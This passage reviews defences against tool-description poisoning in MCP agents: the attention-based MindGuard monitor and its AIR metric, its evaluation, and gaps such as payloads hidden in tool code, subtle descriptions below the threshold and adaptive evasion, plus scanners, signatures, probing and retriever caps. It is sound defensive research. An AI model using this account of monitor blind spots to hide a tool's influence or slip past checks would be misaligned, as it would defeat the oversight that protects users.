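Suppose the model has written four output tokens. An input token that gets a quarter of its attention from each of them has an entropy of 1, so the filter treats it as a sink. If one of them instead supplies 97% of the attention and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.12 and the filter keeps the input token.

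Without this filter, average precision on Qwen3-8B fell by 36%. A simpler version that removed the most-attended tokens without checking their entropy did just as badly on that model, probably because it also deleted words that mattered. On two other model configurations, the simpler version worked almost as well as the full filter, so a developer who tested only those might have thought the entropy check unnecessary.

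### Total Attention Energy

MindGuard then measures the link between each input part *s* and each output part *t*. It squares the filtered attention weights between them and adds up the squares. Wang and colleagues call the result Total Attention Energy (TAE):

TAE(*s*, *t*) = Σ *A*[*i*, *j*]², for every token *i* in *t* and every token *j* in *s*

Squaring keeps many tiny weights from adding up to a large score. If a long description has 100 tokens with a weight of 0.003 each, and a short one has three tokens with a weight of 0.1 each, both have a total weight of 0.3. But the long description has a TAE of 100 × 0.003² = 0.0009, and the short one has a TAE of 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, about 33 times as much. Wang and colleagues borrowed the idea from signal processing, where engineers use a signal's energy to separate it from background noise. Adding the weights without squaring them gave worse results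 on every model in this comparison.

Sadani and Kumar define TAE differently. For an output token *u* and an input token *v*, they square the attention weight in every layer *l* and every attention head *h*, a head being one of the attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. They then add up the squares:

TAE(*u*, *v*) = Σₗ Σₕ (αₗₕ(*u* → *v*))²

MindGuard adds attention across layers before squaring, while Sadani and Kumar's formula squares first, so they can give different results. For example, with two layers of one head each, both weighted 1 by MindGuard, a token that receives attention of 0.4 in one layer and none in the other gets 0.16 under both definitions. If it receives 0.2 in each layer, MindGuard gives (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16, while Sadani and Kumar's formula gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

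Sadani and Kumar's formula also leaves out the sink filter. A developer who built the monitor from their description would therefore get a different system from the one Wang and colleagues tested, and possibly a much less accurate one.

### The decision dependence graph

MindGuard builds a new decision dependence graph for each call. The graph's nodes are the parts of the context, and an arrow runs from every input part to the tool name and to the arguments. MindGuard uses the TAE values as the arrows' weights, normalising them so that they are comparable. Wang and colleagues adapted the graph from the program dependence graph, which software analysts use to trace how one part of a program affects another.

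The arrows to the tool name show what influenced the choice of tool, so a poisoned description that makes the model call the wrong tool should produce an anomaly there. The arrows to the arguments show where their values came from, so a poisoned description that changes an argument, such as an email recipient, should produce an anomaly in those arrows.

An operator can also use the graph to enforce specific rules, such as requiring that an email's recipient come from the user. Wang and colleagues compare this with CaMeL, a defence that tracks where the values in an agent's plan came from. CaMeL trusts the model that writes the plan, so if a poisoned tool description gets that model to write an attacker's address, CaMeL records the address as coming from the user. In their example, the graph links the address to the poisoned tool, and MindGuard blocks the email.

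### The Anomaly Influence Ratio

The monitor uses a single ratio computed from the graph, the Anomaly Influence Ratio (AIR, renamed DIR in a later version of the paper). The simplest method would be to set two limits and raise an alarm when an uncalled tool's weight is above one and the query's weight is below the other. Wang and colleagues replaced these limits with the ratio because they found that suitable limits varied between servers, which differ in how many tools they offer and how they describe them.

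For an uncalled tool *s* and an output part *t*,

AIR(*s*, *t*) = *w*(*s*, *t*) / (*w*(*q*, *t*) + *w*(*c*, *t*))

where *w* is the weight in the graph, *q* is the user's query and *c* is the called tool. MindGuard computes the ratio for every uncalled tool, once for the tool name and once for the arguments. If any value is above the threshold, it blocks the call and names the tool responsible.

A ratio works better than a fixed limit when the number of tools changes. Normalisation makes each attention weight smaller as more tools share the total, but it divides the top and bottom of the ratio by the same amount, so the effect cancels out. In the tests, adding tools to the context did not make MindGuard less accurate.

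The example below uses invented weights. In the normal call, the user asks for a new directory and the model calls the tool that creates one. In the poisoned call, the model responds to the same request by reading a private file.

| | Normal call | Poisoned call |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the user's query | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Weight of the called tool | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weight of the uncalled tool | 0.05 | 0.60 |
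| AIR | 0.05 / 0.90 ≈ 0.06 | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 |

With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would allow the first call and block the second. That threshold is quite demanding, because MindGuard blocks a call only if an uncalled tool has more than 90% as much attention energy as the query and the called tool combined.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that any call that passes the check meets a standard they call policy-based decision-level security. The proof rearranges the inequality AIR < τ, where τ is the threshold, into

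*w*(*s*, *t*) < τ × (*w*(*q*, *t*) + *w*(*c*, *t*))

This is true, but it only limits how much attention energy an uncalled tool can have relative to the other two. Whether a call within that limit is safe depends on how well attention tracks influence, which only experiments can establish.

### What the tests measured

The poisoned calls in the evaluation come from MCPTox, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Five of MindGuard's eight authors also worked on MCPTox. For each test case, the MindGuard team put the poisoned tool at a random position among the legitimate ones and recorded what the model did. They labelled a call poisoned if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the planted instructions, and normal if it ignored those instructions and completed the user's request. They discarded other outcomes, including calls to the poisoned tool itself.

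They tested five open models, running two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All five are now old and much smaller than the models that leading agents use.

| Model | Poisoned calls | Normal calls | Average precision | Attacks traced to the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68 | 744 | 93.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 289 | 606 | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64 | 755 | 87.1% | 100% |
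| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 343 | 580 | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4, reasoning | 676 | 204 | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 87 | 571 | 81.6% | 100% |
| Gemma2-9B | 187 | 858 | 94.7% | 100% |

For a monitor, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of poisoned calls that it catches. Average precision combines the two across all thresholds. A perfect monitor scores 100%, and the score for random guessing equals the share of calls that are poisoned. This share was 77% for Phi-4 and 8% for Qwen3-14B, so the monitor's score of 87.1% for Qwen3-14B is a much bigger improvement over chance than its 96.8% for Phi-4.

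Another measure, AUC, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned call scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random scoring always gives 50%. Phi-4 had the lowest AUC of the seven, at 90.8%, while Qwen3-14B without reasoning reached 96.3%.

The last column of the table covers only the attacks that MindGuard detected. A score of 100% therefore means that MindGuard traced every poisoned call it detected to the correct tool, but it may have missed other attacks. MindGuard classified every call correctly on more than 80% of the servers, so its detection errors were concentrated on the remaining few.

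The monitor reuses attention weights that the model has already computed, so it needs no extra model calls or tokens. It added less than a second to each call, or under 5% of the running time, on a server with one Nvidia A100 chip.

### Two kinds of harmless call

All the normal calls in the table have a poisoned description in the context, but the model did not follow the planted instructions. Wang and colleagues wanted a second set of harmless calls that looked more like everyday use, so they took requests and tools from ToolACE, a dataset of ordinary tool calls with no poisoned descriptions. This clean set has 420 to 585 calls per model configuration.

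Average precision was higher against the clean set, ranging from 94.4% on Mistral-7B to 99.4% on Qwen3-8B. The paper's headline claim of 94% to 99% comes from these results. With the harder MCPTox calls, average precision ranged from about 82% to 98%.

A model can give an instruction some attention without following it, which probably explains why the MCPTox calls are harder to classify. But the two sets also contain different tools and requests, so the poisoned text may not explain the entire gap between the scores.

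If MindGuard blocks a harmless call when a poisoned tool is present, it interrupts the user but may still lead someone to remove that tool. When no tool is poisoned, a false alarm only interrupts the user and casts suspicion on an honest provider.

The effect of the threshold on Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, was as follows:

| AIR threshold | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms with a poisoned tool present | False alarms in a clean context |
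|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 removed nearly all the false alarms and only slightly reduced detection. At 0.9, MindGuard caught 62 of the 68 poisoned calls and wrongly flagged about seven of the 744 normal ones. With reasoning turned on, MindGuard caught 87.4% of poisoned calls at the same threshold, with false alarm rates of 0.5% and 0.4%.

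These are good results, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the share of poisoned calls caught runs from about 82% to 96%. There were no false alarms in the 479 clean calls for Qwen3-8B, but the actual rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would have about six wrongly blocked each day.

The clean set also contains only the first turn of each ToolACE conversation, so it does not cover calls that depend on earlier results. Suppose an agent looks up Dana's address and then sends her an email. The address comes from the first call's result, which is in the graph but not in the AIR formula. With invented weights of 0.80 for that result, 0.05 each for the query and the email tool, and 0.10 for an uncalled tool, the AIR would be 0.10 / 0.10 = 1.0. MindGuard would block a legitimate email even though the uncalled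 tool had little influence. Nobody has shown how often this happens, but agents often work in several steps. Wang and colleagues say they still need to develop methods for attacks that unfold over multiple turns.

### Comparison with other detectors

In the later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues compare MindGuard with several existing defences. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B without reasoning:

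| Defence | How it works | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard | Looks for strong attention to uncalled tools | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| MCIP | Uses a trained model to check the request and the resulting call | 9.2% | 57.4% |
| LLM Detector | Asks a language model whether the input contains an injection | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| MELON | Checks whether the model acts similarly without the user's request | 8.4% | 47.1% |
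| Attention Tracker | Monitors selected attention heads for signs of prompt injection | 5.9% | 26.5% |

MindGuard's precision here implies about four false alarms instead of seven, so the threshold or the data probably changed slightly between versions.

The other defences did badly. About 8% of the calls were poisoned, so flagging calls at random would also have had a precision of about 8%. CaMeL caught no poisoned calls because it trusts the planning model that reads the tool descriptions.

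Part of MindGuard's lead comes from the choice of test. MELON and Attention Tracker were designed for other forms of prompt injection, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to poisoned descriptions. For example, they ran Attention Tracker with its default threshold, which may not suit text that is mostly tool definitions. The comparison is good evidence that these detectors do not work on tool poisoning without further changes, but weaker evidence of how MindGuard would compare with a detector built for the same attack.

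## Whether the monitor would catch this attack

Sadani and Kumar devote one sentence to defending against adversarial paraphrase. They recommend running MindGuard alongside the gate "to detect anomalous attention energy on newly promoted schemas". They do not define "anomalous", set a threshold or explain how the middleware should respond to an alarm, and they did not test the combination.

To follow this advice, a developer could run MindGuard unchanged, so that it raises an alarm when a tool the model did not call has too much influence on a call. Alternatively, the developer could build a new monitor that scores every newly promoted schema, including that of the tool the model calls.

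"Newly promoted" also leaves unclear whether a tool that returns to the active set counts as new. The middleware chooses the set again for each message, so a tool can enter on one turn, drop out on the next and return later. A monitor limited to new schemas would also miss the summary pool.

### The same tool with different payloads

Suppose a user again writes, "Email Dana tomorrow's weather for New York." Someone has published a tool called city_forecast and tailored its description to match weather questions. It scores 0.55, between get_weather at 0.57 and send_email at 0.46. With *k* raised to 3, the middleware promotes all three tools.

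The table gives invented attention weights for three calls the model might write, depending on what city_forecast contains.

| | Payload in the text | Payload in the code | No payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool the model calls | send_email, with the wrong recipient | city_forecast | get_weather |
| Weight of the user's query | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Weight of get_weather | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Weight of city_forecast | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
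| Weight of send_email | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest AIR | 0.50 / 0.35 ≈ 1.43 | 0.10 / 0.85 ≈ 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 0.58 |

**Payload in the text.** Instructions in the schema of city_forecast have changed the email's recipient. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would block the email and identify city_forecast as the cause. MindGuard was built for this kind of attack. Sadani and Kumar's advice makes sense here because the gate has let in a poisoned tool that looked relevant, and the monitor can still detect that tool's influence on a call to another tool.

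If the payload is in the code of city_forecast, the harm happens when the model calls the tool and the code runs. MindGuard computes no AIR for city_forecast, because it scores only the tools that the model did not call. The highest AIR is get_weather's, and it is far below the threshold. The called tool's weight is in the denominator, so if city_forecast took attention away from get_weather, the ratio would fall and the call would look even safer.

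Wang and colleagues deliberately left this case out. They treat a direct call to the poisoned tool as invalid and assume it will not run. They reason that malicious servers usually lack authority for high-risk operations, and that ordinary permission systems can easily detect such behaviour. This is plausible for a weather tool that tries to read a private key, but less convincing for one that secretly records whatever the model sends it, because a weather tool must receive some information to work.

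Extending the monitor to called tools would not solve the problem, because attention, like the similarity score, depends on text that does not include the tool's code. If a benign tool and a malicious one have identical schemas, the attention weights for the same call are identical too. If the schemas differ, a monitor might flag suspicious wording, but it would still have no information about the code.

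Once the tool has run, its output enters the context and may contain instructions, as in the A2M experiments. AIR leaves out earlier results, so it would not flag a result that steered the next call. An operator could add specific rules to MindGuard's graph, but would have to anticipate which values need protection.

### Relevant tools are supposed to attract attention

In the last column of the table, city_forecast is harmless. The model chose between it and a similar weather tool, and called the other one. The AIR of 0.58 would not raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.9, but a threshold of 0.5 would falsely flag an honest provider.

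A semantic gate might make such cases more common because it removes most irrelevant tools, so the uncalled tools that remain are among the closest matches in the catalogue. Wang and colleagues measured MindGuard's low false alarm rates without a gate, and nobody has shown whether those rates would hold for an active set full of similar tools.

The difficulty is worse for a monitor that scores every newly promoted schema. Sadani and Kumar write that a successful tool call involves high attention energy on the selected tool's schema, and they treat the gate's similarity score as a proxy for the attention energy a tool will receive. If they are right, the gate promotes the tools that should attract a lot of attention, so high attention energy on a promoted schema would usually mean that the system was working as intended.

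The monitor needs a normal level of attention to compare against before it can flag a level as anomalous. MindGuard's ratio provides one for uncalled tools, but not for the called tool. It would also be hard to set one normal level for every called tool, because of the same differences between servers that led Wang and colleagues to use a ratio.

A history of honest calls could help, but a new tool has none. If it is malicious from its first call, its records will make the attack look normal. *ChainWatch* (2026) describes MCPShield, another defence, which uses past behaviour to decide how far to trust a server and to detect changes. This could expose a tool that turns harmful later, but an adversarial paraphrase attack doesn't require the tool to change.

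The monitor could instead use a tool's similarity score to predict how much attention the tool will receive, and flag any tool that receives more. But a description written to match the request has a high score, which would raise the predicted attention. The monitor would therefore allow the most attention to the tools whose descriptions match best, including an attacker's.

Even a signal that separates attacks well needs a suitable threshold. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested Attention Tracker, one of the detectors that Wang and colleagues compared with MindGuard. On one benchmark it had an AUC of 100% to two decimal places but missed 69% of the attacks. Some threshold would therefore have separated nearly all the attacks from the harmless inputs, but the detector used a different one.

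### Who can read the model's attention

Sadani and Kumar call their gate model-agnostic because it needs no access to the model's internals. A monitor would fit naturally into the middleware's check after the model responds, but a commercial model's API normally returns only the response, not the attention weights.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) also concludes that a model provider or an operator of an open-weight model can use MindGuard, but a third party calling a closed model cannot. *DriftNet* (2026) notes the same limitation in other detectors based on a model's internal state. Many developers could therefore install the gate but not the monitor meant to protect it.

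Wang and colleagues intend MindGuard mainly for companies that provide their own models, and also for organisations that run open models themselves. A company that controls both the model and the tool search could combine them without giving anyone else access to its attention weights.

Even with access to the model, monitoring can take a lot of compute. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an attention tracker by researchers at Google DeepMind. The company controls Gemini, but the researchers used Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller open model, because of the compute required. The test is therefore not evidence of how well the method works on Gemini itself.

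The monitor may need a lot of memory. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) found in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that storing attention maps raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. A full map has an entry for every pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the input length. Tool Attention's summaries and schemas come to about 7,200 tokens per turn, which would make the maps about 12 times as large.

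Better software could avoid most of this. Kawasaki and Lee point out that their detectors need only the attention from the final input token, not the full map. MindGuard needs only the attention from the model's output tokens. Wang and colleagues' overhead figures cover time and tokens but not memory.

One option for developers without access to the model's attention is the detector proposed in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), which reads the content of tool calls and can run at a gateway outside the model. The paper gives less detail about attacks that do not change the agent's observable behaviour. For example, if a poisoned tool description leads the agent to send an ordinary-looking email to the wrong recipient, the call may contain little evidence of the cause.

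Another option is to use a different model's attention. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces a bad output back to the passages that caused it. Where the original model was closed, it used the small open model Llama 3.1 8B instead. In one test, attackers' instructions in long documents made GPT-5 give the wrong answer 60% of the time. Removing the five passages that the smaller model ranked highest reduced this to zero.

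The method starts with an output that someone already knows is bad and returns a fixed number of passages, so it does not decide whether an attack has happened, as a monitor must. It also took about 19 to 44 seconds per case on long documents, which is too slow to check every tool call. A developer could plausibly use it after an incident to look for the tool description responsible, although these tests used documents and an agent's stored memories rather than tool descriptions.

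### How reliable attention is as a warning

Independent tests of attention-based detection mostly concern Attention Tracker. It reads the attention from the final token of the prompt, before the model starts its response. For each selected attention head, it computes a focus score:

focus = attention to the instructions / (attention to the instructions + attention to the data)

It then averages the scores. A low average suggests that text in the data, such as an email the agent has opened, has drawn the model away from the user's instructions.

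Kawasaki and Lee tested this method on five small models, all now old. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, used two newer open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B, and separated injections that changed the model's behaviour from those that failed. The two studies' results for Attention Tracker were as follows:

| Study | Attacks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki and Lee | Injections in short, single-turn prompts | 97% |
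| Kawasaki and Lee | Emails sent to a simulated assistant | 89% |
| Kawasaki and Lee | Tool results in the InjecAgent benchmark | 72% |
| Kawasaki and Lee | Tool results in the AgentDojo benchmark | 57% |
| Gupta and Tembey | Successful injections, Qwen and Gemma | 95% and 89% |
| Gupta and Tembey | Failed injections, Qwen and Gemma | 69% and 64% |

An AUC of 57% is barely better than guessing. Kawasaki and Lee attribute the low score to AgentDojo's long, structured tool outputs, where the focus scores of attacked and harmless inputs largely overlapped. In one model, about 42% of the attention heads focused more on the user's instructions during an attack, while Attention Tracker relies on the opposite pattern. The test included only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figures are uncertain.

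Attention was still informative when Kawasaki and Lee trained a simple classifier on the focus scores of all the heads, including those that moved in the unexpected direction. The classifier reached an AUC of 94% on AgentDojo when trained on other samples from that benchmark, but only 62% to 65% when trained on different data. A monitor may therefore need examples from the setting in which it will be used, which is another reason to worry about new tools.

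Gupta and Tembey's results are more encouraging. Attention Tracker detected successful injections much better than failed ones. Another detector, PIShield, did the opposite, with an AUC on Qwen of 64% for successful injections and 90% for failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield detects whether an attack is present, whereas attention reflects whether the untrusted text is influencing the response. MindGuard is also meant to detect influence, so these results support its basic idea on newer models than Wang and colleagues used.

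However, Gupta and Tembey used a single prompt format that clearly separated the user's task from the untrusted content, whereas an agent's context is messier. The model also has to read tool descriptions to choose a tool, so attention to a provider's text is not suspicious in itself.

The Google DeepMind test falls between these results. With a threshold set to catch more attacks, the tracker detected 87% of one type of automatically generated attack and 69% of another, with a 10% false positive rate. A separate classifier that read the text detected more attacks and produced no false positives. Shi, Lin and colleagues concluded that external detectors like this classifier were the most robust defence they tested on Gemma.

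*AttnTrace* provides further evidence that raw attention is noisy. When Wang, Geng and colleagues averaged the attention each passage received, 77% of the passages they picked out in one test were malicious. This rose to 99% when they averaged over only the most-attended tokens in each passage and repeated the calculation on random subsets of the context.

*AttnTrace* found that the most-attended tokens were often attention sinks such as full stops, and suggests that models may use these tokens to collect information about a sentence. It therefore relies on them. This explanation fits poorly with MindGuard's design, which filters out many of these tokens. Each method worked in its own tests, so researchers evidently do not yet agree on what attention to these tokens means.

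The same work gives one reason to think a gate could help a monitor. On long documents, Attention Tracker missed 64% of a basic type of injection, but 21% when *AttnTrace* first narrowed the text to three passages. A gate also shortens the context, but MindGuard may benefit less, because Wang and colleagues found that its accuracy did not fall as they added tools.

None of these studies tested MindGuard. Attention Tracker compares instructions with data before the response begins, while MindGuard compares individual tools as the model writes a call. Kawasaki and Lee also placed their attacks in tool results, not tool descriptions. The AUC of 57% therefore does not estimate MindGuard's accuracy, but it is a good reason to test MindGuard on long agent tasks before relying on it.

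### Whether an attacker could hide the influence

Wang and colleagues argue that a poisoned description would be hard to hide from their monitor, MindGuard. To hijack a call, the description has to move the model's decision away from the user's request, and the model takes in information from its context through attention. Earlier research showed that a single attention head can be manipulated without changing the output, but MindGuard combines many heads and layers. An attacker would need to keep attention to the description low across all of them while still changing the decision. Attackers also can't normally see a closed model's attention weights.

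This argument is plausible, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is "a heuristic, not a formal proof" and do not guarantee perfect detection. They also overstate what an attacker would need. Attention to the poisoned tool does not have to be negligible, because MindGuard raises an alarm only above a threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested two subtler poisoned descriptions on Qwen3-8B with reasoning, which had AIR values of 0.51 and 0.38. They count both as detectable because the values were higher than those of clean samples. But a threshold of 0.9 would miss both, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch only one. A threshold of 0.3 would catch both, but it would also flag 8.2% of calls in clean contexts and 30% of normal calls with a poisoned tool present. They also report that models mostly ignored descriptions this subtle, so attacks of this kind may be rare, but two examples are too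 few to show how often MindGuard would miss them.

Attackers who adapt to the detector have defeated some attention-based methods, including Attention Tracker in tests by Jia and colleagues. *AttnTrace* withstood an adaptive attack designed by its own developers, so this weakness may not be universal. Wang and colleagues did not test MindGuard against an attacker trying to evade it.

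## Other checks before and after a tool is loaded

Developers who cannot read a model's attention can still check a tool's description, code and behaviour. Some checks run before a tool enters the catalogue, and others run when the agent searches for tools or calls one. The studies below did not combine these checks with Sadani and Kumar's gate, but they indicate which kind of payload each check can address.

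### Filters that read the description

A text filter checks each tool's description before the model reads it and rejects any that look malicious. It is useful mainly against payloads in the text.

The 2025 experiments on ToolHijacker included some early filters. Known-answer detection gives a language model a simple task, such as repeating a phrase, along with the tool description. If the model fails, the description has probably interfered. Perplexity detection measures how well a language model can predict a text, because planted text often reads less naturally than ordinary prose. A windowed version scores short stretches of the text separately.

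The researchers tested 28 malicious descriptions, seven for each combination of two tool libraries and two variants of the attack.

| Filter | Malicious descriptions missed |
|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 28 of 28 |
| Perplexity of the whole description | 27 of 28 |
| Perplexity of short stretches | 22 of 28 |

The filters wrongly flagged no more than 3% of legitimate descriptions, but they were nearly useless against this attack. ToolHijacker's descriptions are coherent text about the user's task, so they contain little odd wording for the filters to detect. Two models trained to ignore planted instructions still chose the malicious tool for 87% to nearly 100% of queries. These defences are simple by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

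A newer approach uses a second language model to judge what a tool description is meant to do. Jamshidi and colleagues tested this on agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5, with six workplace tools. They reworded descriptions to encourage the agents to use more sensitive information than a task required, without an explicit command. They also tested signed descriptions, which reveal later changes, and fixed rules that block risky patterns.

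| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards only | 41.2% | 6.5% |
| Signed descriptions | 47.0% | 8.2% |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 12.9% |
| Vetting by a language model | 63.6% | 18.8% |
| All three | 72.2% | 21.6% |

Vetting helped most, but even the full combination let through more than a quarter of the attacks, and the share of tasks completed fell from 93.5% to 78.4%. Vetting may also interfere with legitimate use more than the table shows, because the paper elsewhere gives vetting's false positive rate as 28.2%.

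Honest providers often write descriptions that look risky. Jamshidi and colleagues collected 420 descriptions from public examples and found that 24.5% contained wording they class as risky, such as references to user data or automatic actions. A filter strict enough to catch subtle attacks will probably flag many honest tools.

### Descriptions written from the code

A developer can also discard the provider's description and generate a new one from the tool's code. The system in *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically. It finds the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, removes the comments and has a language model describe the rest. An agent then tries out the tool, and the system deletes any claim from the description that the results contradict.

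If a semantic gate used these descriptions, its scores would no longer depend on the provider's wording. A tool advertised as a weather forecaster that actually looks up exchange rates should get a description about exchange rates and stop matching weather questions.

In a test of ordinary use with 52 tools from 12 MCP servers, an agent completed an average of 87.7% of 208 tasks with the generated descriptions, compared with 84.1% with the originals. The system used Gemini 3 Flash to produce a description in about 26 seconds for 1.3 cents.

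In smaller security tests, Ye and colleagues compared seven publicly known poisoned descriptions with their replacements, which contained none of the planted instructions or misleading claims. They did not run the attacks on an agent.

In another experiment, a language model repeatedly renamed parts of the code in 12 tools to make the tools sound better than the originals. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the renamed version between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The rate did not rise steadily, but the top of that range suggests a provider may still have some influence over the description.

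Generated descriptions conveyed a tool's functions better than its safety. When Ye and colleagues removed one feature from a tool, agents chose the altered version over the original 18.8% of the time, compared with 41.6% when they removed its security checks instead.

More importantly, a truthful description can still match a request. If city_forecast does return forecasts, a description generated from its code will also resemble weather questions. The new description might mention a harmful side effect, but Ye and colleagues did not test this. They assume the code is not overtly malicious and leave such code to malware scanners, which they consider effective. They also exclude tools whose source code is unavailable. They dropped eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because those eight were remote or required a paid account.

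### Whether scanners find harmful code

MindGuard is also designed on the assumption that harmful code is easy to detect. Hu and colleagues tested how well six scanners detect malicious tools, using 1,300 standalone tools (100 for each of 13 harmful behaviours) and their 5,727 altered versions of real tools. The table gives the share of tools missed, averaged over the 13 behaviours.

| Scanner | What it was designed for | Standalone tools missed | Altered real tools missed |
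|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Malware in general | 100% | 99.7% |
| Semgrep | Risky patterns in source code | 99% | 57% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | Agent tools | 85% | 63% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Agent tools | 70% | 63% |
| Tencent A.I.G | Agent tools | 59% | 63% |
| Bandit | Risky patterns in source code | 41% | 14% |
| Combined scanner | | 26% | 8% |

Surprisingly, several scanners did better on the altered tools, where ordinary code surrounds the harmful function. They were probably flagging the ordinary code. Hu and colleagues also report high false positive rates on harmless tools, so a low miss rate does not mean that a scanner found the harmful function.

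Detection also depended on the type of harm. Among the standalone tools, the combined scanner missed 17% of those that stole or misused information and 16% of those that corrupted data or downloaded other programs. It missed 46% of those that disrupted the user's system.

Harmful tool code is therefore not easy to detect, at least with these scanners. Hu and colleagues created the malicious code for their tests, so the miss rates might differ for tools that attackers have published. Scanning source code is also impossible when a tool runs on the provider's server and the provider keeps the code private.

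### What a signature or a stable identity proves

A digital signature lets a client check whether a description has changed. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If even one character changes, verification fails.

A valid signature proves that the key holder signed this exact text, but not that the text is true or the code is safe. The provider of city_forecast can sign its description like any other provider, and the signature stays valid as long as the text is unchanged. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that such checks do not prevent the initial attack, which explains why signatures raised the block rate so little in their poisoning test.

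Signatures are more useful against a rug pull, in which a provider changes a tool's description after approval. But the provider can sign the new description too, so the client must also compare it with the approved version. If a reviewer signs the description instead, the signature proves that the reviewer approved it. How much protection that gives depends on how carefully the reviewer examined the tool.

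A tool's code can also change while its description stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, look for such changes by testing the tool's responses. When a developer first admits a tool, their system records its responses to up to 512 test inputs, called probes. Before a later use, it sends a secret random selection of those probes to the tool. It ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and computes the average difference from the record:

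*D* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *d*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *r*(*x*ᵢ))

Here *m* is the number of probes, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the tool's current response to probe *x*ᵢ, and *r*(*x*ᵢ) is the recorded response. The function *d* measures the difference between the two responses on a scale from 0 to 1. If *D* is too large, the system refuses the tool. If several tools could be the one on record, it picks the closest match, or none if the best two are nearly tied.

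Suppose a changed tool responds differently to a fraction *p* of inputs. The chance that at least one of *m* independent random probes exposes the change is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

If a change affects 5% of inputs, 32 probes have about an 81% chance of producing at least one different response. But a single different response may not exceed the threshold. In one test, changes affecting one input in 20 got past the original thresholds on 14 of 22 tools, even when the system used every stored probe. After seeing these results, Chen and colleagues added sharper thresholds, which caught smaller changes.

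They also tested the system on an agent carrying out 16 tasks with tools whose behaviour had changed after approval. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without verification and in nine with it. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never triggered the change. The benchmark scored every task as successful in both conditions, so task success alone would not have revealed the errors.

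A change in a tool's behaviour does not prove malice. Over eleven weeks, Chen and colleagues found that 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses even though their servers' recorded versions stayed the same. Three of the seven were weather tools with updated content, and the researchers did not consider any of the changes evidence of malice.

Stable responses do not prove that a tool is benign either. If a tool was already malicious when the developer recorded its responses, the system will treat the malicious behaviour as correct. It also cannot detect side effects that leave the responses unchanged. If city_forecast has returned accurate forecasts and secretly stored users' requests since its first day, it will pass every check.

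### Limits on what the retriever returns

Some defences change which tools the retriever returns. They can make either kind of payload less likely to reach the agent, but most do not examine the payload. Jawad and Brunel tested six defences against ToolFlood by adding 100 malicious entries to their library of 11,759 tools. The retriever returned five tools per query, and GPT-4o chose among them.

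| Defence | How it works | Attack success | All five places filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Prompt Guard | Removes text that looks like a prompt injection | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Hybrid search | Combines embeddings with word matching | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Duplicate removal | Removes tools that closely resemble a higher-ranked one | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Diversity ranking | Favours tools that differ from those already picked | 74.6% | 40.2% |
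| Reputation-aware ranking | Adds reputation to the similarity score | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| Publisher cap | Allows at most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard made no difference because the malicious entries contained no instructions for it to detect. An adversarial paraphrase with its payload in the code can also contain none.

Reputation-aware ranking weighted similarity at 0.7 and reputation at 0.3. Legitimate tools had a reputation of 1 and malicious ones 0.3, which gave legitimate tools an advantage of 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21 points. A malicious tool could overcome this with a similarity lead of more than 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.30, and many evidently did. The test also assumed that the operator already knew which tools deserved a low reputation. In practice, a new honest provider might have a low reputation too.

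The publisher cap worked best because all 100 malicious entries came from one account. No more than two of them could appear among the five results, so the model always had legitimate tools to choose from. GPT-4o still chose a malicious tool for 41.4% of queries, close to the 40% expected if it chose at random from five tools, two of them malicious. Jawad and Brunel warn that an attacker with several accounts could get around the cap, so it works only if publisher identities are hard to fake.

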